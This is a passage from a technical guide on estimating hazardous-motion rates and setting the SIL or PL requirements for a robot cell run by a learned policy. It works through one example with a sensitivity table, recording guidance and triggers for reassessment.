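When an assessor sets the PLr for a safety function, IFA allows them to assume that independent safeguards, such as a mechanical guard or another safety function, work. If the owner adds a mechanical end stop after the trials, the assessor can review the recordings and remove the events that the stop would have physically blocked. If the stop was in place during the trials, the rate already reflects its effect.

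### One cell worked through

The following cell is an illustration. An arm with a learned policy picks small parts from a bin. A trained worker comes to the bench every 20 minutes and spends a minute changing a tray. A hazardous event is any movement of the arm or its load past the front edge of the bench. The log covers 1,500 hours with the same policy version in the same cell. It contains two hazardous motions, one of which a protective stop cut short. The upper 95% bound is

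6.3 / 1,500 = 4.2 × 10⁻³ events per hour

or 8.4 in a 2,000-hour year. The average is 1.3 × 10⁻³.

A blow from the gripper could break a hand, so severity is 3. The worker visits more than once an hour, so exposure is 5. The arm gives little warning but the worker has some room to move, so avoidance is "rarely", or 3. The bound gives a Pr of 5 by the conversion above. The class is then

5 + 5 + 3 = 13

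which requires SIL 2, or PL d.

ISO 13849-1 leads to the same level. The injury is serious, so S2 applies. IFA puts the limit for F1 at one visit every 15 minutes and a twentieth of the operating time. The worker comes every 20 minutes and is there for exactly a twentieth of the time, so F1 just applies. Pilz lists five factors for avoidance. Three of them have low, middle and high grades, and middle grades on all three are enough for P2. This arm has middle grades for its speed, the worker's chance of stepping back and the chance of recognising the danger in time, so P2 applies. S2, F1 and P2 give PL d. Eight events a year is not reasonably a "low" rate, so the level is not reduced.

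The next table shows how far the estimate could be wrong before the safeguards changed.

| Upper bound per hour | Pr | Class | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 × 10⁻² (ten times higher) | 5 | 13 | SIL 2, PL d |
| 4.2 × 10⁻³ (from the log) | 5 | 13 | SIL 2, PL d |
| 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ (ten times lower) | 4 | 12 | SIL 2, PL d |
| 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ (100 times lower) | 1 | 9 | SIL 1, PL b or c |

A tenfold error in either direction does not change the result, which matters because an error that large is plausible. The worker was in reach for only 75 of the 1,500 hours, and neither event happened during that time. If the policy behaves differently when someone is present, those 75 hours can support an upper bound no lower than 0.04 events per hour, almost ten times the overall figure.

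To justify SIL 1, the bound would have to fall to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which requires 28,000 event-free hours. An assessor who borrowed the exposure limits would get SIL 1 immediately, because a Pr of 2 gives class 10, which corresponds to SIL 1. In this cell, that unsupported choice of scale distorts the result more than a tenfold error in the rate would.

The other scores matter more here. If the worker could not avoid the arm at all, the class would be 15 and the requirement would be SIL 3. Under ISO 13849-1, if visits lasted 90 seconds instead of 60, they would take up more than a twentieth of the time, which would change the exposure parameter to F2 and raise the requirement to PL e. Timing visits for a day could therefore affect the design more than another thousand hours of logging.

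In other robot cells, the required SIL may depend more on the rate. If the worker could probably avoid the arm, the class would be 11, the lowest that requires SIL 2. A tenfold lower rate would then reduce the requirement to SIL 1. The assessor should work through the table again for each cell.

### What to record

The file should contain the rate itself as well as the score. The score of 5 is enough to set the PLr, but hazardous motions that the scanner cannot sense reach people in proportion to the rate, so anyone estimating those accidents needs the number. For the example cell, the record might read:

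| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event definition | Any part of the arm or its load passes the front edge of the bench with the motors powered; one event lasts until everything has been behind the edge for ten seconds |
| Conditions | Part types and their shares, pace, bench layout, camera positions, lighting, and one trained worker every 20 minutes |
| Policy version | Identifier of the network parameters, with speed limits, camera settings and standing instructions |
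| Hours | 1,500 with the policy in control, 75 of them with a person in reach |
| Events | Two, with recordings; one stopped by the scanner |
| Method | Poisson bound at 95% confidence, with the number of hours fixed in advance |
| Assumptions | Constant rate, independent events, no missed events, and a yearly test of the safety function |
| Result | 4.2 × 10⁻³ per hour; Pr 5; class 13; SIL 2 or PL d |

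People leave out the assumptions more often than any other entry, but later reviewers need them most. For example, the reliability of "no missed events" depends on how the recordings were checked, so the record should include whether a person reviewed all of them, a sample, or only the moments that the software flagged.

### What reopens the estimate

Lundteigen explains that machine builders must repeat the risk assessment as they improve or redevelop the design. A learned policy may change every month, so it helps to decide in advance what reassessment each kind of change requires.

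After **a policy update**, the old version's record no longer applies, so the assessor goes back to the highest class until there are new data. The example cell already has a Pr of 5, so its PLr stays the same and the owner doesn't need new safety hardware. But if a cell has PL c hardware because its old policy earned a "low" rating, an update immediately removes the justification for that hardware. This is a practical reason to design for the highest class from the start. Even in the example cell, the assessor must check whether the new version triggers more stops, moves in ways that the scanner cannot sense, or jams more often and so brings the worker to the bench.

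A new task can change every score. If the same arm starts picking knives, severity may rise from 3 to 4 and the required SIL from 2 to 3, even if the arm moves as before. A new layout, a moved camera or a different pattern of visits should also prompt a review of the estimate.

**Too many events** suggest an unnoticed change. For the example cell, the limit could be two hazardous motions in a block of 500 hours. At the average rate in the log, a block has a 3% chance of exceeding this limit, which gives about one false alarm in eight years. The chance rises to 96% if the rate increases tenfold, but only to 15% if it doubles. Small changes can therefore go undetected for a long time, so the assessor should also recalculate the bound from all the hours at least once a year.

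Some events should reopen the estimate the first time they happen, including any contact with a person, any hazardous motion that the safety function failed to sense, and any kind of motion that the event definition does not cover. Similarly, IEC requires manufacturers of older medical software to assess reports of incidents and near incidents from users and from their own staff.

A limit on the number of events works only if someone is counting them. If the robot has worked for a month and the log shows no new hours, the estimate should be reopened for that reason alone.
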